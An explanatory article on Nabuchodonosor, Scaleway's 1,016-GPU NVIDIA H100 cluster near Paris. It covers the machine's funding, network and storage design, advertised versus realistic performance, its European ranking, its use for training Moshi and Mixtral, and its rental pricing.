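# Nabuchodonosor: Scaleway's 1,016-GPU AI supercomputer near Paris

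## What is Nabuchodonosor, and who paid for it?

Nabuchodonosor 2023, or Nabu for short, is a computer cluster for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its 127 servers hold 1,016 H100 chips, the leading data-centre product of the American chip designer NVIDIA in 2023. The French telecoms group Iliad bought the machine in the third quarter of that year through its cloud subsidiary, Scaleway, which rents it out to companies and researchers. It is in the DC5 data centre in Saint-Ouen-l'Aumône, a town about 30 kilometres north-west of Paris. Iliad put the cost at €64 million and promoted Nabu at its launch as the most powerful "cloud-native" AI supercomputer in Europe.

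### What a GPU cluster is for

The H100 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. Training an AI model is similar work. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The software repeats this many thousands of times with further batches. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which a GPU can split among thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel.

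One GPU is far too few to train a large model. Each H100 in Nabu has 80 GB of memory, which can't hold both a large model and the running records that training needs. Time is the harder limit, because a job that occupies all of Nabu for 30 days would take a single GPU about 83 years, even if the model fitted. So the software spreads the model and the text over many GPUs, which have to exchange results at every step before any can continue. A thousand GPUs in unconnected servers would be of little use for this. The Next Platform's *The Champagne Bottle Of AI Supercomputers*, a feature sponsored by NVIDIA, describes the goal as thousands of processors that behave like one giant computer, and gives the training time for a reasonably large model as weeks to months.

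A start-up that needs such a machine for a few weeks has little reason to buy one and can rent computing from a cloud provider instead. iliad Group's annual report, *Document d'enregistrement universel 2023*, defines public cloud as on-demand, self-service access, over a network, to shared computing resources that customers can configure. Scaleway owns and runs the servers, and it bears the risk that expensive chips sit idle. Customers connect remotely, load their data and pay for the computing they reserve or use, usually by the GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour).

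### Niel, Iliad, Scaleway and OpCore

Iliad mainly sells telephone and internet service, as Free in France, iliad in Italy and Play in Poland. It ended 2023 with 48.5 million subscribers and annual revenue of €9.24 billion. Its founder and chairman is the billionaire Xavier Niel. According to the annual report, Niel's holding company controls 95.83% of Iliad's capital and voting rights, and the shares left the Paris stock exchange in October 2021. His control helps explain why newspapers often wrote that Niel was buying a supercomputer when the buyer was Iliad.

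Scaleway is the seller. According to The Next Platform, its predecessor, Online SAS, began selling web hosting and domain names in 1999. The company started renting out dedicated servers in 2006 and moved into cloud services some years later. Damien Lucas was chief executive when Nabu opened and still held the post in October 2026, when Scaleway (2026) announced its first supercomputer outside France, in Sweden.

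The building, DC5, belongs to a different part of the Iliad group. OpCore, the group's data-centre subsidiary, operates it and mainly provides colocation, meaning floor space and electrical power for other people's servers. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Iliad had split OpCore from Scaleway in June 2023, three months before the Nabu announcement. Customers who want time on Nabu deal with Scaleway.

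Nabuchodonosor is named after a 15-litre champagne bottle, which holds as much as twenty ordinary ones. Champagne makers name their largest bottles after biblical kings, in this case Nebuchadnezzar. Scaleway named a smaller machine, with 16 H100s, after a smaller bottle, the Jeroboam. Jeroboam, or Jero, consists of two eight-GPU servers of the same kind as Nabu's, and Scaleway aimed it at customers training smaller, more specialised models. NVIDIA names Free Pro as a customer of Jero. Free Pro is the business telecoms brand of Iliad, Scaleway's parent company.

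### Purchase and launch in autumn 2023

Iliad announced the purchase on 26 September 2023. It is unclear how far the installation had got by then. In its press pack, iliad Group (2023) described the machine on one page as already installed at DC5 and on another as still to be installed there. Data Center Dynamics reported that the work was under way. The champagne name was not in the pack and came on 5 October, when Scaleway (2023) published its commercial offer, launched Jeroboam and declared Nabu available.

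On 14 November, in its third-quarter results, iliad Group (2023) called the supercomputer a first step towards offering its customers more computing power. On 17 November Scaleway held an AI conference, ai-PULSE, at Station F, Niel's start-up campus in Paris. There Niel presented Kyutai, a new non-profit research laboratory that was to do its computing at Scaleway.

Accounts of the construction time differ, perhaps only because they count from different starting points. In its customer case study *Accelerating AI Development in Europe*, NVIDIA says the installation took "just two months" and was the fastest ever for this kind of system. If Nabu was ready on 5 October, work would have begun around early August. Yann-Guirec Manac'h, Scaleway's head of hardware research and development, told The Next Platform that it took "just a few months", apparently counting from the first talks to the first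 training run. Both statements can be true, but neither comes with a start date. Both also appear in material that NVIDIA published or paid for, so the speed record is NVIDIA's own claim, without independent support.

Speed was also why Scaleway bought the whole system from NVIDIA, according to Manac'h, who said the company wanted to be running as soon as possible and thought NVIDIA's reference design was the best way to do that. It bought a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's standard cluster design, which specifies the servers (NVIDIA's own DGX H100s), the network that joins them, the storage and the software. Cloud companies can also assemble clusters themselves, using servers, network switches and storage from different manufacturers. The storage company DDN and the hardware supplier PNY also took part in the project.

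The purchase included help from NVIDIA's engineers. According to The Next Platform, Scaleway used NVIDIA's installation service, and the design was simulated in NVIDIA Air, software that models a cluster before it is built. Scaleway had years of experience with servers for websites and databases, but Nabu was its first AI supercomputer. Manac'h also described the risk of mixing suppliers, although he was talking about a later cluster's network. If the GPUs, network cards and switch chips come from three companies and something fails, he said, "the finger pointing is going to be a nightmare."

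Readers would expect a feature paid for by NVIDIA to recommend buying everything from NVIDIA, but Scaleway's later choices make the explanation more believable. It had Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell build later clusters, while staying close to NVIDIA's reference designs. Scaleway seems to have bought the full package because it was in a hurry and had not built such a machine before. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, since a cluster earns nothing until customers can use it.

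### The €200 million plan

Press reports in September 2023 associated the project with €200 million in spending. According to Light Reading's *Iliad plots €200M splurge on AI*, Niel told the news agency AFP that about this much would go to several AI projects, including the supercomputer, a research laboratory and an annual conference. Scaleway repeated the total on 5 October. Some reports, such as Digital TV Europe's *Xavier Niel's Iliad sets out plan to create European AI champion* (2023), gave the whole sum as the cost of the supercomputer. That sum is more than three times the cost Iliad later recorded.

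Bloomberg's *Billionaire Xavier Niel Invests €200 Million in French AI Push* (2023), which draws on an interview with Niel, gives the best early breakdown of the money. Half of the €200 million was for the laboratory. The other half covered the computing capacity and investments in start-ups such as Mistral AI and Poolside AI, which develop AI models. It is not quite clear whether the money came from Iliad or from Niel himself. Scaleway described it as an investment by Iliad, while Bloomberg wrote of Niel investing it. Niel owns nearly all of Iliad, so the difference may have mattered little to him, but it means that nobody can look up the €200 million as a single line in Iliad's accounts.

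The laboratory's share grew before it opened. In September Iliad wrote in its English press pack that over €100 million had "already been invested" in it. The French version uses the word *doté* (endowed), which is more accurate because the money was committed to future research and little of it can have been spent before the laboratory opened. By 17 November there were more donors. Kyutai (2023) listed three co-founders in its launch release: Iliad, the French shipping group CMA CGM, and Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Iliad and CMA CGM each gave €100 million, and the release put the total at nearly €300 million. Berthelot and Patel (2023) reported from the conference, in *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit*, that Schmidt did not disclose a figure. That leaves a little under €100 million for Schmidt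 and any donors Kyutai did not name.

Kyutai started with six researchers, several of them from Meta and Google DeepMind, under Patrick Pérez, previously scientific director at the car-parts maker Valeo. In September, and again in its results of 14 November, Iliad said the laboratory would help build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The launch release promises open research, new algorithms, and large models that handle sound and images as well as text, but does not mention artificial general intelligence.

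Iliad's gift to Kyutai did not pay for Nabu, but the laboratory was to use Scaleway's machines. Neither the September pack nor the launch release says whether Kyutai would pay for that computing or receive it as a further contribution. If it pays, some of Iliad's donation comes back to Iliad as Scaleway's revenue. Niel had a similar double role with Mistral AI, which NVIDIA lists among the users of Nabu. Berthelot and Patel note that Niel and CMA CGM's chief executive, Rodolphe Saadé, were seed investors in Mistral.

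### The purchase price

Iliad spent €64 million on the supercomputer in 2023, out of the €1.5 billion that the group invested in France that year. The figure comes from its annual report, which it filed with Luxembourg's financial regulator on 10 April 2024. The group's results for the year, published a month earlier as iliad Group's *A year of exceptional growth* (2024), gave no separate price for the machine. They cited it, along with a stock of new internet boxes, as a reason why capital expenditure in France had stayed high.

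This is the company's own figure, and no outside source confirms it. It is still much more reliable than anything in the press coverage, because it appears in a regulated filing whose accuracy Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, attested. It is also consistent with Bloomberg's breakdown, which implies a maximum of about €100 million for everything other than the laboratory.

The €64 million averages about €63,000 per GPU, or just over €500,000 per eight-GPU server. These averages are not the price of an H100, because a SuperPOD also includes a network, storage and software, and Iliad did not itemise the sum. It is unclear whether the sum includes Jeroboam's two servers. Companies do not normally count running costs such as electricity and staff as capital expenditure, so the cost of operating Nabu is additional.

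Nabu accounted for about 4% of Iliad's capital expenditure in France that year, most of which went on mobile and fibre networks. Businesscoot, a market-research site, puts the 2023 sales of Scaleway, Iliad's subsidiary, at roughly €100 million. If that is right, Nabu cost nearly two-thirds of a year's sales, and Scaleway would have found it hard to buy without a rich parent company.

Subtracting the laboratory's €100 million and Nabu's €64 million from the plan leaves about €36 million for the start-ups, the conference and any other hardware. Businesscoot reports a different split, with €100 million each for Scaleway and Kyutai, which would leave nothing for start-ups. Bloomberg's version is probably more accurate because it came directly from Niel, but Iliad has not published a breakdown.

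## How is the machine built, and was it Europe's largest?

### From chip to cluster

Each of Nabu's 127 DGX H100 servers, or nodes, has eight GPUs, two Intel processors with a total of 112 cores, and 2 TB of ordinary memory. The Intel processors run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs, which do nearly all of the arithmetic. Each GPU has 80 GB of its own memory, so a node has 640 GB of GPU memory and the cluster has 81,280 GB, which matches the total on Scaleway's product page for Nabu, *Custom-built GPU Clusters*.

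The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, within a node and over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, between nodes. NVLink gives each GPU 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total, or 450 GB/s each way. Each GPU also has its own InfiniBand link of 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 GB/s each way, about a ninth of NVLink's speed. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a node. A common approach is to split each layer of a model across the eight GPUs of one node, which have to swap results constantly. Other nodes get different layers or different batches of text, which takes less communication.

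The InfiniBand network follows an NVIDIA design that connects about a thousand GPUs through two layers of 64-port switches. GPUs plug into "leaf" switches, which plug into "spine" switches that have no GPUs attached. Each leaf switch splits its ports equally, with 32 for GPUs and 32 for links to the spine. A full cluster of 128 nodes has 1,024 GPUs, so it needs 1,024 ÷ 32 = 32 leaf switches. Together these have 32 × 32 = 1,024 links to the spine, which require 1,024 ÷ 64 = 16 spine switches. The Next Platform reports the same counts for Scaleway's InfiniBand clusters.

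Engineers call this kind of network non-blocking. If all 32 GPUs on a leaf switch send data to other parts of the cluster at once, the links going up have enough capacity to carry it. With half as many links going up, which would be cheaper, some of that data would have to queue. Queues are expensive in training because a step can't finish until the slowest exchange does. (They can still form in a non-blocking network if too much traffic happens to take the same route.)

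NVIDIA also specifies which GPU plugs into which switch. The nodes come in blocks of 32, and each block has eight leaf switches. The first GPU of every node in a block connects to the first switch, the second GPU to the second switch, and so on. Data between GPUs in the same position on different nodes of a block therefore passes through only one switch. This suits training, where GPUs in matching positions often hold matching pieces of the model and exchange the most data.

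Nabu has 127 nodes, one fewer than four full blocks of 32. NVIDIA (2023) explains why in a footnote to its SuperPOD reference architecture. The appliances that monitor and manage the InfiniBand network also have to plug into the leaf switches, but 128 nodes would fill all 1,024 ports. The design therefore leaves out one node, which frees eight ports, and the appliances use four of them. This makes 1,016 the standard number of GPUs for a SuperPOD of this size. Scaleway later had several InfiniBand clusters with exactly 1,016 H100s, while its first Ethernet cluster, which does not need those management connections, has 1,024.

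### Is it really a four-exaflop machine?

Scaleway advertises Nabu at up to 4,021.3 petaflops, or about 4 exaflops. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The advertised figure is the rated speed of one GPU multiplied by 1,016, not a speed measured on the machine. NVIDIA's data sheet rates Nabu's version of the H100 at 3,958 teraflops (3.958 petaflops) in FP8, an 8-bit number format.

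The asterisk next to that rating on the data sheet stands for sparsity. The H100 can skip multiplications by zero if every group of four numbers contains two zeros, which doubles its nominal speed. Few of a model's parameters are zero during training, and developers rarely force half of them to be, so they normally get no benefit. In another edition of the sheet, NVIDIA (2024) adds that the starred figures are half as high without sparsity. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of the university's cluster, applies the same rule to the 3,958 figure.

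The table gives Nabu's theoretical peak in several formats. "Dense" means without sparsity.

| Number format | One H100 (teraflops) | All 1,016 (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 with sparsity, as advertised | 3,958 | 4,021 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 2,011 |
| 16-bit, dense | about 990 | 1,005 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 68 |

The 16-bit row probably best shows the computing power customers were renting in 2023, because most developers then trained large models in 16-bit formats. Nabu was a one-exaflop machine by that measure, a quarter of the advertised figure. Actual training runs are slower still, since GPUs sit idle for part of every step until data arrives.

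Scaleway was following NVIDIA, which also assumes sparsity when it rates a DGX H100 node at 32 petaflops in FP8. The inflated figure does little harm when a buyer compares two H100 clusters, because both sellers will probably calculate theirs the same way, but it is misleading in comparisons with older machines, whose operators usually quote 64-bit speeds.

### Storage and checkpoints

The nodes share 1.8 petabytes (PB) of storage, which has its own InfiniBand network so that saving a file does not slow traffic between GPUs. Scaleway says the storage reads at 2.7 terabytes per second (TB/s) and writes at 1.95 TB/s. The product page labels these speeds "per DGX", but they must be totals for the cluster, because NVIDIA puts the maximum storage traffic of one node at 80 GB/s. The write speed comes to about 15 GB/s per node.

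Training a language model depends more on the shared storage's write speed than on its read speed, because the training run has to save checkpoints. Text is compact, and according to NVIDIA, text datasets generally fit in the nodes' local caches, so a node can read the data from shared storage once and then reuse its own copy.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a half-trained model, from which training can restart after a fault. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, says large clusters depend on checkpoints because all the nodes work in step, so a single broken component can stop the whole job. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,000 GPUs, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. If failures are proportional to the number of GPUs, a job on all of Nabu would stop about once every two days. Without checkpoints, a training run of several weeks would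 have almost no chance of finishing.

According to MLCommons, a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 912 GB. Most of that is optimizer state, the running records that the training software uses to decide how to adjust each parameter. At 1.95 TB/s, Nabu would save the file in 912 ÷ 1,950 = 0.47 seconds. MLCommons's rule of thumb is about twenty checkpoints between expected failures, which for Nabu means one every two and a half hours. Training normally pauses during a save, so the pauses would total around five seconds a day.

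The advertised speeds look like the manufacturer's ratings, so real saves would take longer. The supplier, DDN (2024), rates its AI400X2 storage unit at 90 GB/s for reading and 65 GB/s for writing, and the smallest version holds 60 TB. Thirty of these units would give exactly the advertised 2.7 TB/s, 1.95 TB/s and 1.8 PB. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* gives measured results for Aurora, an American supercomputer. Part of Aurora's storage wrote at nearly 1 TB/s and saved a 405-billion-parameter model in under 10 seconds. That checkpoint is 5.29 TB, so dividing size by speed would predict a little over five seconds. Even if Nabu took several times as long as the calculation suggests, the pauses would hardly matter.

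If Scaleway did buy thirty units, it is not clear why it needed so many. DDN recommends 16 for a cluster of 128 nodes. NVIDIA's most demanding guideline for a cluster of this size is a write speed of 250 GB/s, an eighth of Nabu's. Even at that speed, saving the 912 GB checkpoint would take under four seconds. Capacity doesn't explain the number of units either, since DDN sells the same unit with up to 500 TB. Scaleway may have wanted the extra units to serve many customers at once or, at least as plausibly, to train on images. For large images, NVIDIA recommends 4 GB/s of read speed per GPU, and Nabu has about 2.7.

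### Cooling

NVIDIA rates each H100 at up to 700 watts, almost all of which ends up as heat. Nabu's building, DC5, was a mail-sorting office until 2013 and opened as a data centre in 2018. It cools its server rooms mainly with outside air. According to Scaleway's *Discover DC5*, fans push filtered air from the ceiling into the aisles in front of the servers. When the outside air is too cold, the system mixes in warm exhaust from the servers. When the outside air is above 30°C, evaporating water cools it on the way in. This keeps the aisles at about 30°C all year. The server rooms have no conventional air conditioning, although chillers and a store of ice cool the rooms for electrical and telecoms equipment.

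Scaleway designed DC5 for up to 6 kilowatts (kW) per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The eight GPUs in one Nabu node can draw 5.6 kW, not counting the processors, fans and network cards. NVIDIA's example layout puts four nodes in a rack and uses more than 40 kW. So OpCore, which runs the building, must have given Nabu's racks more power than the original design allowed.

Data centre efficiency is usually measured by power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Scaleway defines it as the building's total power consumption divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, so a perfect score is 1.0. The product page lists a PUE of 1.16 for DC5, which means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses use another 16 kilowatt-hours for every 100 that reach the servers. Scaleway compares this with an industry average of 1.55 and says that DC5 uses 30–50% less energy than traditional data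 centres, but those two ratios imply a saving of 25% for the same computing.

The 1.16 figure may be too low for a normal year. Scaleway's *Environmental Leadership* page gives DC5 a PUE of 1.25 for 2024. That is only about 8% better than the EU average of 1.36 in *Energy-Efficient Data Centres*, a factsheet from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases.

### "The most powerful cloud-native AI supercomputer"

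On 26 September 2023, iliad Group called Nabu "the most powerful cloud-native AI supercomputer deployed to date in Europe". Europe already had at least one more powerful AI supercomputer, so the claim could hold only among cloud-native machines.

TOP500, the standard reference for comparing supercomputers, lists the world's 500 fastest twice a year. It ranks them by Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Entry is voluntary, and Nabu has very probably never been entered. No Scaleway or Iliad machine is in the top 392 places of the June 2026 list, which go down to about 3.4 petaflops. Nabu is much faster than that, and machines usually stay on the list until faster ones push them off.

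A similar cluster gives an idea of the Linpack score Nabu would have had. DeepL, a German translation company, has 68 DGX H100 nodes with 544 GPUs in Sweden. Digitalisation World's *DeepL deploys largest NVIDIA DGX H100 SuperPOD in Europe* gives the cluster's Linpack result as 21.85 petaflops. At the same speed per GPU, Nabu would reach about 41 petaflops. This estimate is rough because clusters with the same chips can differ quite a lot on this test.

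Europe's fastest machine at the time was LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. *Supercomputing Conference SC23* (2023), a report from the German climate computing centre DKRZ, ranks it fifth in the world in November 2023 with a Linpack score of 380 petaflops, about nine times Nabu's estimated score. Leonardo, a public machine in Italy, has a score of 241 petaflops. Linpack is a poor guide to AI performance because training doesn't need 64-bit precision, but LUMI also reached 2.35 exaflops on HPL-MxP, a test closer to AI work that allows lower precision for most of the calculation. This measured speed is higher than Nabu's theoretical peak in either dense 16-bit or dense FP8.

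Iliad's press pack does not define "cloud-native". The term normally describes software written to run in a cloud, but here it seems to mean a machine that a cloud company rents out to customers. Under that meaning, LUMI and Leonardo don't count because they are publicly owned and mainly serve research, and DeepL's cluster doesn't count because DeepL uses it to train its own translation models. The headline about DeepL having the largest DGX H100 SuperPOD in Europe can't have been true for long, since Nabu is the same type of system with nearly twice as many GPUs.

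Another cloud company, Amsterdam-based Nebius, had a larger cluster by mid-November 2023. Its machine, ISEG, is in Finland, though TOP500 lists it under the Netherlands. TOP500's *ISEG* entry doesn't give the number of GPUs, but we can calculate it from the 218,880 "cores" listed. TOP500 counts an H100 as 132 cores, so a node with eight H100s and two 48-core processors has 8 × 132 + 2 × 48 = 1,152 cores. Dividing 218,880 by 1,152 gives exactly 190 nodes, or 1,520 H100s. The same method gives the right answer for the French supercomputer Jean Zay, whose number of nodes is public. ISEG therefore had about 50% more GPUs than Nabu. It scored 46.54 petaflops and entered the November 2023 list in 16th place.

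Iliad's claim was wrong from the start if ISEG was already running on 26 September, but it may have been true for a few weeks if ISEG started in October or November. TOP500 gives only the year ISEG was installed, 2023, so it is unclear which happened. Nabu's own start date is also a little uncertain, because Scaleway only declared it available on 5 October.

Europe could also have had larger cloud clusters that nobody entered in the TOP500 list, since American cloud companies don't submit everything they own. Microsoft has a cloud cluster in the Netherlands on the list, but it uses older GPUs and scored 16.59 petaflops, well below Nabu's estimate. TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) ranks Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud machine in the United States with H100s, third in the world with 561 petaflops, so being in a cloud would not have stopped Scaleway from entering Nabu and getting some independent support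 for its claim.

Nabu's lead in H100s within France lasted until 2024. CNRS, the national research centre, announced an extension of Jean Zay with 364 nodes and 1,456 H100s, 43% more than Nabu has. It expected the extension to be fully available to users in early summer that year. The state awarded €40 million for the project, while Iliad recorded €64 million for Nabu. The two sums may not cover the same things, and Jean Zay already had a site, staff and buildings, but the difference is large enough to suggest that buying a complete system from NVIDIA in a hurry was expensive.

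By 2026 Nabu was small even by European standards. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, was fifth on the June 2026 list with a score of 1,000 petaflops. Its core count implies that it has 23,536 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. That is about 23 times as many GPUs as Nabu has.

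## Who trained models on it, and what does access cost?

Scaleway says that Kyutai trained its voice assistant, Moshi, on Nabu, and that Mistral AI trained its language model, Mixtral, there. The evidence for Moshi is very good because outside researchers have seen Kyutai's logs. It is weaker for Mixtral because Mistral also used a second cloud company.

### Kyutai and Moshi

Moshi is a model that people talk to out loud. Most voice assistants chain several programs: one transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it out. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes several seconds and loses the speaker's tone of voice. Moshi works on the audio directly and can listen and speak at the same time. It responds in about 200 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 230 milliseconds typical between people.

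Kyutai first trained Helium, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then trained Moshi, starting from Helium, on 7 million hours of audio, mostly in English. The last stages used much smaller sets of two-sided conversation, including 2,000 hours of phone calls and over 20,000 hours of synthetic speech. Défossez and colleagues write that they used H100s and trained at Scaleway, but they don't name the cluster.

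*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the cluster as Nabu. The researchers work at French universities and public research laboratories, and Kyutai gave them its training logs, so their figures for computing time do not depend on claims by Scaleway or NVIDIA. The logs cover 3,534 training runs, and Kyutai supplied separate totals for Helium. In all, Moshi took 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 372 GPU-years, over nine months.

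Nabu's 1,016 GPUs can supply 1,016 × 0.75 = 762 GPU-years in nine months. Moshi therefore used up to 49% of that capacity, the equivalent of 496 GPUs running day and night. The true share may be lower because Kyutai also rented nodes elsewhere for three months, and López-Rauhut and colleagues lacked the data to separate that work. Even so, Kyutai, which started with six researchers, probably used a large part of Nabu.

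### Where the computing time went

Less than 4% of the 372 GPU-years went to the final training runs, which produced the versions Kyutai released. Using all of its GPUs, Nabu could have done those runs in about five days and the whole project in four and a half months.

Designing and tuning the models took 71% of the computing. Failed runs took 10% and debugging about 4%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model without one of its features to find out how much that feature matters. Kyutai did most of these analyses and studies after finishing the model, and together they used roughly three times as much computing as the final training.

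The runs varied widely in size. Kyutai discarded 1,472 of them but stopped most of those early. Excluding Helium, 19 runs used 30% of the computing, at more than three GPU-years each. A run of that size would take at least four and a half months on a single eight-GPU node, so these were the runs that really needed a cluster. But 42% of runs used less than one GPU-day. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest doing more of the debugging on small models and cheaper hardware.

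4% is an unusually low share for the final run. Earlier studies found 31% for the language model BLOOM and two-thirds for the first OLMo models, although a later study of OLMo found 18%. López-Rauhut and colleagues think Moshi's share is low partly because Kyutai was a new laboratory starting from nothing, and partly because their own count includes work that other studies leave out. They add that speech-to-speech models were new, so Kyutai had no established method to follow. Helium supports this last explanation, because it is a fairly standard text model and its final run took about 15% of its total computing. Moshi's ratio is therefore a poor guide to other projects, but a customer who budgeted only for Moshi's final run would have underestimated the total by a factor of at least 25.

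### Energy, carbon and water

López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that developing Moshi used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 727 people in France use in a year. They put the emissions at 319 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and the water consumption at 19 million litres.

The electricity use was calculated from the GPU-hours because nobody had measured it during the runs. The assumed GPU utilisation was 95%, based on what Kyutai's researchers had observed. This is probably too high for debugging and early experiments, but using 50% instead would lower the emissions estimate by at most 18%.

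About a third of the emissions, 105 tonnes, came from making the hardware. That figure assumes the equipment lasts four years and is in use 60% of the time. A six-year life would lower total emissions by 11%.

The remaining 214 tonnes came from electricity, and the figure is this low because France relies heavily on nuclear power. The same work in Poland would have emitted about 3,200 tonnes. Nuclear power stations need a lot of cooling water, however, and electricity generation accounts for more than 17 million of the 19 million litres. Cooling at the data centre took only about 1 million. (One table in the study has these two labels the wrong way round, but its text and formulas agree.)

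These totals leave out data collection, hardware disposal, the water used in chip manufacturing, and any use of Moshi since its release.

### Did Mistral train Mixtral on Nabu?

Scaleway says on its product page that Mistral used Nabu to build Mixtral. It also quotes Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, who told the ai-PULSE conference in November 2023: "We're currently working on Scaleway SuperPod, which is performing exceptionally well." Mensch did not mention Mixtral there, but Mistral released the model the following month, which is consistent with Scaleway's claim.

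The best evidence comes from Mistral's own paper, *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024), which thanks the CoreWeave and Scaleway teams for technical support during training. This confirms that Mistral used Scaleway. But CoreWeave, an American cloud company, also rents out large GPU clusters, and the paper doesn't say which company hosted which part of the work.

Nabu was big enough to do all of Mixtral's training. Mixtral is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains eight blocks of parameters and a small router selects two for each token. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token, so it takes much less compute to train than its size suggests. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections.

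Jiang and colleagues do not give the number of tokens, so any estimate has to assume one. Five trillion is reasonable. Défossez and colleagues write that Mistral's earlier 7-billion-parameter model and Google's Gemma used up to three times as much computing as Helium, which would mean up to about 6 trillion tokens for a model of that size. With 5 trillion, Mixtral needed

6 × 13 billion × 5 trillion = 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

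At 40% of Nabu's dense 16-bit peak of 10¹⁸ operations per second, the run would have taken around 11 days.

Helium's final run offers a check on the 40%. It took about 8.1 GPU-years, based on the shares López-Rauhut and colleagues report. By the same rule of six operations, it needed 8.8 × 10²² operations, so the GPUs ran at 35% of their peak. (The footprint study's 95% is a separate measure of how hard the GPUs were working, used to estimate electricity use.) At 35%, Mixtral would have taken 13 days to train. Mixtures of experts can be harder to run efficiently, but even at 20%, training would have taken a little over three weeks. Scaleway declared Nabu available on 5 October, about two months before Mixtral came out.

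So Mistral could have trained Mixtral entirely on Nabu, or it could have done the main training at CoreWeave and used Nabu for fine-tuning, the much shorter stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It could also have done the reverse, or split the work evenly. Scaleway's claim in its technical documentation is about Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct, the fine-tuned version. Both companies acknowledge working together, so it seems likely that Mistral did at least part of Mixtral's training on Nabu, but the size of that part is unknown. Mistral has since started its own infrastructure business, which it describes in *Mistral Compute*.

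Scaleway also exaggerates how good Mixtral was, saying that it outperformed existing closed and open models on most benchmarks when it came out. Jiang and colleagues claim only that it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most tests. They also reproduce a December 2023 ranking, based on people's preferences between chatbots, in which Mixtral was the best open model but well behind GPT-4 Turbo and slightly behind two versions of Claude.

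### Hugging Face, start-ups and other users

Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models, tested part of Nabu. Scaleway's *Build, train, and deploy your AI with the sovereign European cloud* quotes the company as calling the results "very appropriate" compared with other cloud providers and saying that more tuning could improve them greatly. This is weak evidence about Nabu's speed, because Scaleway gives no numbers with the quotation and Hugging Face was a Scaleway partner. The quotation also doesn't show that Hugging Face used Nabu to train a model.

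The partnership was a start-up programme that Scaleway and Hugging Face ran with Meta and Station F. According to NVIDIA, it was to give selected French start-ups access to H100s in Scaleway's cluster. Scaleway also has its own start-up programme, which offers computing credits and technical support. Neither source says how many companies received time on Nabu or how much they got.

Scaleway names Qubit Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, as another customer for its GPUs, but does not say whether Qubit used Nabu. Qubit could instead have rented a few GPUs from Scaleway's ordinary cloud.

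### How Scaleway sells access

Customers can't rent Nabu through a web form. Scaleway's *GPU-powered infrastructure*, a page from around the start of 2024, lists the price of Nabu and Jeroboam as "depending on your project". On the current product page, Scaleway invites customers to define the cluster they need for the next one to three years and then talk to its staff.

In *Scaleway*, an outside review from the research firm SemiAnalysis's ratings of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel likewise write that customers with large jobs have to contract for an entire cluster. They say this model suits well-funded projects and that Scaleway charges a "European premium" for keeping data in Europe under European rules, but they don't give a figure. They rate the service "Silver", which they define as adequate but with noticeable gaps compared with the best providers.

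It is unclear what Kyutai and Mistral paid. A weak sign that Kyutai was a paying customer is that Défossez and colleagues thank Hugging Face for donating the computing to run Moshi but mention no donation from Scaleway, where they trained it. Kyutai could still have had a discount because of its ties to Iliad.

### What would it cost at list price?

The closest product with a public price is Scaleway's H100-SXM instance, a virtual server with two, four or eight GPUs of the same type as Nabu's. Customers pay for it by the minute. The prices on Scaleway's pages seem inconsistent. *High-performance GPU Instances* advertises it from €2.88 per GPU per hour, while *Choose the right GPU* lists €6.61.

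Most of the difference is a labelling mistake. The €6.61 is marked as a price per GPU, but according to a footnote it covers two, so each costs about €3.31. The €2.88 is the old rate per GPU on the eight-GPU server. Scaleway raised that server's price from €23.03 to €25.33 an hour on 1 June 2026, which is €3.17 per GPU. In its price announcement, the company blamed inflation and the rising cost of hardware, especially memory and storage.

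The table applies the €3.17 rate, before tax, to the jobs described above.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi, final training only | 0.12 million | €0.4 million |
| Mixtral, if it took 11 days on all of Nabu | 0.27 million | €0.9 million |
| Moshi, whole project | 3.26 million | €10.3 million |
| All of Nabu for a year | 8.90 million | €28.2 million |

At the rate before June 2026, Moshi would have cost €9.4 million and a year of Nabu €25.6 million.

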